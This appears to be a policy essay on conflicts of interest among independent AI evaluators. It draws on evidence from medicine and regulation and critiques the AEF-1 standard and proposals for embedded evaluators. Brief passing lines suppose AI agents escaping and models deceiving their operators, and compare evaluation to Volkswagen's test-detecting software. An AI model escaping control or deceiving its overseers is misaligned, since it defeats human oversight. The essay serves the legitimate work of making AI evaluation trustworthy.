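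Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant guessed high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when participants didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The warned participants discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, and they earned less than those without a warning. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because participants had been warned.

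A scientist who publishes methods and data has less room to exaggerate than someone guessing about coins, so the effect may be smaller in research. Disclosure can also deter people from accepting conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could turn down the payment that caused the conflict did so more often if they would have to disclose it.

Readers also need the evidence itself, as Cotra argues. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing as much as possible by default, so that others can judge a test's limits and repeat it where feasible.

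People can get around disclosure rules by leaving something out, since editors rarely check. If the questions are too narrow, they can also answer truthfully without revealing a conflict of interest.

### Recusal and cooling-off periods

Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of the judgement, so readers don't have to correct for their bias. A cooling-off period aims to do the same by making people wait between working for a company and judging it, whichever comes first.

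The evidence from drug regulation is mixed. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of these people stood aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority.

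*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the drug's maker voted in the maker's favor about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for members without ties. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. An exclusive tie to one AI company may likewise be more worrying than a career spent at several.

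The hope of a future job can influence people as much as a past job. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found signs that lawyers at the US financial regulator who hoped for private jobs enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. A cooling-off period would remove both temptations, but it would also discourage some good people from taking the work.

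Evaluators embedded in a company also get to know its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests rotating them.

Institutions tend to relax recusal rules when experts are scarce. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary*, which dates from before the funder changed its name, makes a conflicted staff member's obligations depend partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. A field as small as AI safety often has no such reviewer, so the rule is weakest in the fields where people have the most ties.

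### Editorial independence

Researchers with editorial independence decide what to publish, including results the sponsor dislikes. This protects against suppressed findings and softened wording.

A drug company paid Betty Dong, of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper versions. Dong found them equivalent. The contract barred publication without the company's written consent, and the company kept the paper out of print until 1997, more than six years after the study ended. Such terms are common. Kasenda and colleagues (2016) examined the plans of 647 company-sponsored trials, of which 456 described publication rights. In 393 of those, the company could review the manuscript or block it.

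A company can undermine evaluators' right to publish without changing the final report. It might control their notes, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies as a threat to their independence and credibility, or decline to renew their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written terms that last several years, and direct access to the model and computing power instead of access through another organisation. Evaluators have less to fear from publishing a harsh report if the company must still give them access the following year.

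### Registering studies in advance

Researchers who register a study state publicly, before they have any results, what they will measure and how. Readers can then see whether a published success was the only study they ran or the best of 20.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, provide the best-known evidence. They examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute:

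| Published | Trials | Registered in advance | Found a significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | None | 17 (57%) |
| From 2000 | 25 | All | 2 (8%) |

Whether a company had co-sponsored a trial made no difference. A government agency funded every trial, so the earlier successes may have come largely from researchers' own hopes and their freedom to choose among outcomes. But registration coincided with other changes, including better standard care, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps. Comparing the two periods can't separate these causes.

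Registration works only if somebody compares the published paper with the registered plan. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. The others had dropped planned outcomes, added new ones without saying so, or both.

Registration is easier to evade in AI research than in drug research, because a drug company can't run a large trial in secret, while an AI company can quickly run a benchmark and register only the version it likes. To prevent this, companies would have to keep a record of every test run on a model and let a regulator inspect it. Registration also suits some kinds of research better than others. A company can specify in advance how it will test whether a safeguard reduces successful attacks, but investigators looking into why some agents escaped can't list beforehand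 everything they might find.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

A safe harbour is a company promise or legal rule that protects researchers from punishment for testing a system in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop run with MIT and Princeton called for such protection and for standard evaluation practices.

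The Volkswagen scandal shows why it is valuable for researchers to test products without the manufacturer's permission. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University did not need Volkswagen's consent to test the cars on the road, where they measured much higher emissions.

Researchers in computer security already have some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. A copyright exemption covers much of the same work. But in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful behaviour.

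Nobody seems to have measured how much more research a safe harbour produces. A voluntary safe harbour also lets the company decide what counts as good faith. Permission to test a public model doesn't let researchers study unreleased models or users' conversations, so they also need a right of access. The EU gives researchers such a right for large online platforms, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

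### Pooled funding and levies

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund, and somebody else decides which researchers get the money. This deals with the problem in Holman and Bruner's model, where a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it.

The Health Effects Institute was founded in 1980 to study air pollution from vehicles. The EPA and the motor industry each provide about half of its core budget, but neither runs it. One committee chooses the research, and a second, which has no part in that choice, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether they are positive or negative.

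In the 1990s two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA used them to support a new limit, and industry groups demanded the data, which included confidential health records. The institute instead arranged for an outside team to reanalyse both studies:

| | Original estimate of extra mortality | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities study | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society study | 17% | 18% |

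These figures compare the most polluted cities with the least. Carmakers had helped pay for a check whose results supported tighter rules on pollution. The process was slow, and the results appeared in 2000, three years after the EPA had set the limit. This kind of funding may also depend on sponsors wanting different things. If a government wants its AI companies to win a race with China, its half of the money won't balance the companies' half.

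*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that gives stronger evidence on who should choose the auditor. Factories there normally picked and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less.

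The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Rechecking may have been essential, and smoke is much easier to recheck than a model's tendency to deceive its operators.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a system for AI close to the one in Gujarat. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies. The fee would be opt-in, which is a serious weakness if a company can leave when it dislikes its assigned auditor.

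Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund started through the Frontier Model Forum. That would be quicker to set up, but the forum represents the companies under assessment. The forum's report says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

A levy gives companies no choice about paying. Italy has charged drug companies 5% of their promotional spending to support independent research. A levy on AI companies needn't be high, because 0.1% of $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $100 million a year. Companies can still gain influence when the terms come up for renewal. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover much of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, and every five years they negotiate with the agency over what it will do in return.

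Even well-funded assessors may study the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Whoever runs a common fund therefore has to let affected people influence which questions it funds.

### Public testing bodies with legal powers

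A public body with legal powers can examine a company without being invited, get evidence the company would prefer to withhold, and return after publishing a critical report. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded AI evaluators resembles the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the government, and the plant's owner can't remove them. They must also move to another site within seven years.

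The EU's draft rules of March 2026 are the closest equivalent for AI. The AI Act mentions access through a model's ordinary interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft adds access to the servers that run the model and inspection of the system's internal state (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Testers need this access because they can't detect some dangers just by putting questions to a model. Spelling it out in the rules should also leave companies less to argue about in court.

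A body that lacks expertise can make little use of its legal powers. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

A public body also answers to ministers, whose own interests may lead them to replace its leaders or cut its budget. The clearinghouse memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies more exposed to party politics, and that accredited private auditors under public supervision are therefore preferable. Legislators can limit the danger by fixing the leaders' terms and the body's budget for several years, and by requiring it to publish its findings whatever ministers think of them.

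### AEF-1 and the September letter

Since few of the stronger safeguards exist for AI, evaluators have started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, published AEF-1, a 19-page standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes the forum as founded and chaired by Transluce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among AEF-1's authors. They now work for Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively, so people from evaluators helped write the rules for evaluators. This is common in young professions, but it makes outside criticism more valuable.

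The main clauses on independence are these:

- **Clause 2.2** covers control. The company whose system is under evaluation must not control the evaluator, either financially or through its organisation.
- **Clause 2.3** requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Clause 2.4** requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Under item 3, that includes any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator. Item 5 is a question about whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor.

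Clause 2.3 leaves much of the detail to each evaluator. Transluce bars anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The interests of a spouse or dependant count too. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, and it received no money from the companies themselves in 2025.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless gave Transluce 38% of that year's revenue. Few evaluators publish such a figure, and Transluce deserves credit for doing so. But it counts as employees only people who worked for a developer when they donated. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April would not count, although their wealth would still come from Anthropic.

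The forum followed AEF-1 with an open letter on 18 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
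2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board, and redactions should be temporary and limited to certain grounds, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives such findings.
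5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of catastrophic risk. Its conditions go further than companies have so far. For example, when METR assessed Anthropic that autumn, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Accenture, which has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025, would struggle to meet the first condition. The signatories want such conditions codified and enforced, but for now a company that ignores them risks only bad publicity.

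### Bak-Coleman's critique

After Bak-Coleman first disputed evaluators' independence, people involved in the forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes and ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work.

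Much of the criticism is about the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left a company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated that model.
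- Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in METR's report on four companies, one of which was OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

METR deserves some credit for the first example, because Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures. The third shows that a past job needn't make someone lenient toward a former employer. Cunningham had left OpenAI complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy, so a suspicious reader might expect a bias against the company. Readers should know about a past job whichever way it might bias the work.

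Bak-Coleman next criticizes how AEF-1 treats competitors. Clause 2.2 would not forbid OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that was assessing Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

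The remaining objections concern relatives and friends, the hope of future access, and donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Ordinary medical rules would close some of these gaps:

| Gap in AEF-1 | Rules in medicine and science |
|---|---|
| Recent jobs and consulting | Closed. The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Job offers | Closed by some. Nature's journals count anticipated employment |
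| Ties to competitors | Mostly closed. On the panels that write American heart guidelines, members with such ties may join the discussion but not vote |
| Shares held by a brother or sister | Often open. US rules for publicly funded health research cover spouses and dependent children |
| Hope of future access | Open |
| Donors' own shareholdings | Open. Authors usually have to name a funder, but not list what it owns |

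The forum could easily fix the first three problems by replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years", adding a question about job offers, and treating control by a competitor like control by the company itself. It could also widen the duty to report. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* requires investigators to disclose financial interests related to any of their responsibilities at the institution, not just to a single study.

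The last two gaps matter more, and medical journals offer little guidance on them. Medical researchers rarely need a drug maker's permission to study a drug once it is on sale, so journals never had to deal with researchers' fear of losing access. Longer access terms or a legal right to access would help more than adding another question to a disclosure form.

The forum doesn't seem to have published a reply to the second post. Its members could say that AEF-1 sets only minimum conditions, and that clause 2.4 already requires disclosure of any relevant conflict, even if the checklist doesn't cover it. That is a fair reading, but busy people are likely to disclose only the conflicts the checklist covers. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in the first post, has a better general test, under which staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would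 trust the assessment materially less. The test would work better still if an outsider applied it.

### What strict rules would cost

A four-year window is sensible for disclosing ties to AI companies, but using it to ban people with those ties would be drastic. In December 2026, such a ban would exclude everyone who had worked for an AI company since the week after ChatGPT's release. That would rule out most people with experience building the models they would have to examine. The remaining evaluators might be independent but easy to mislead. The dispute over the UN panel involves the same choice between independence and expertise.

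The heart guideline panels suggest a way to keep using insiders' knowledge. A former OpenAI engineer could explain to an evaluation team how training works and which logs to ask for, while people without ties to OpenAI or its competitors wrote the conclusions. A ban of perhaps a year on moving between AI companies and evaluation teams, in either direction, would address the conflict of interest that job offers create without permanently excluding anyone from the field.

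Strict funding rules would be harder for evaluators to follow. An evaluator that refused donations from AI companies, their employees and anyone who owns their shares would lose most of the field's current funders. Employees of AI companies alone provided more than a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue. If evaluators had to give up this money before a levy or public fund existed, companies would face less scrutiny. Legislators who want evaluators to have more independent funding should therefore set up the levy or fund before restricting donations.
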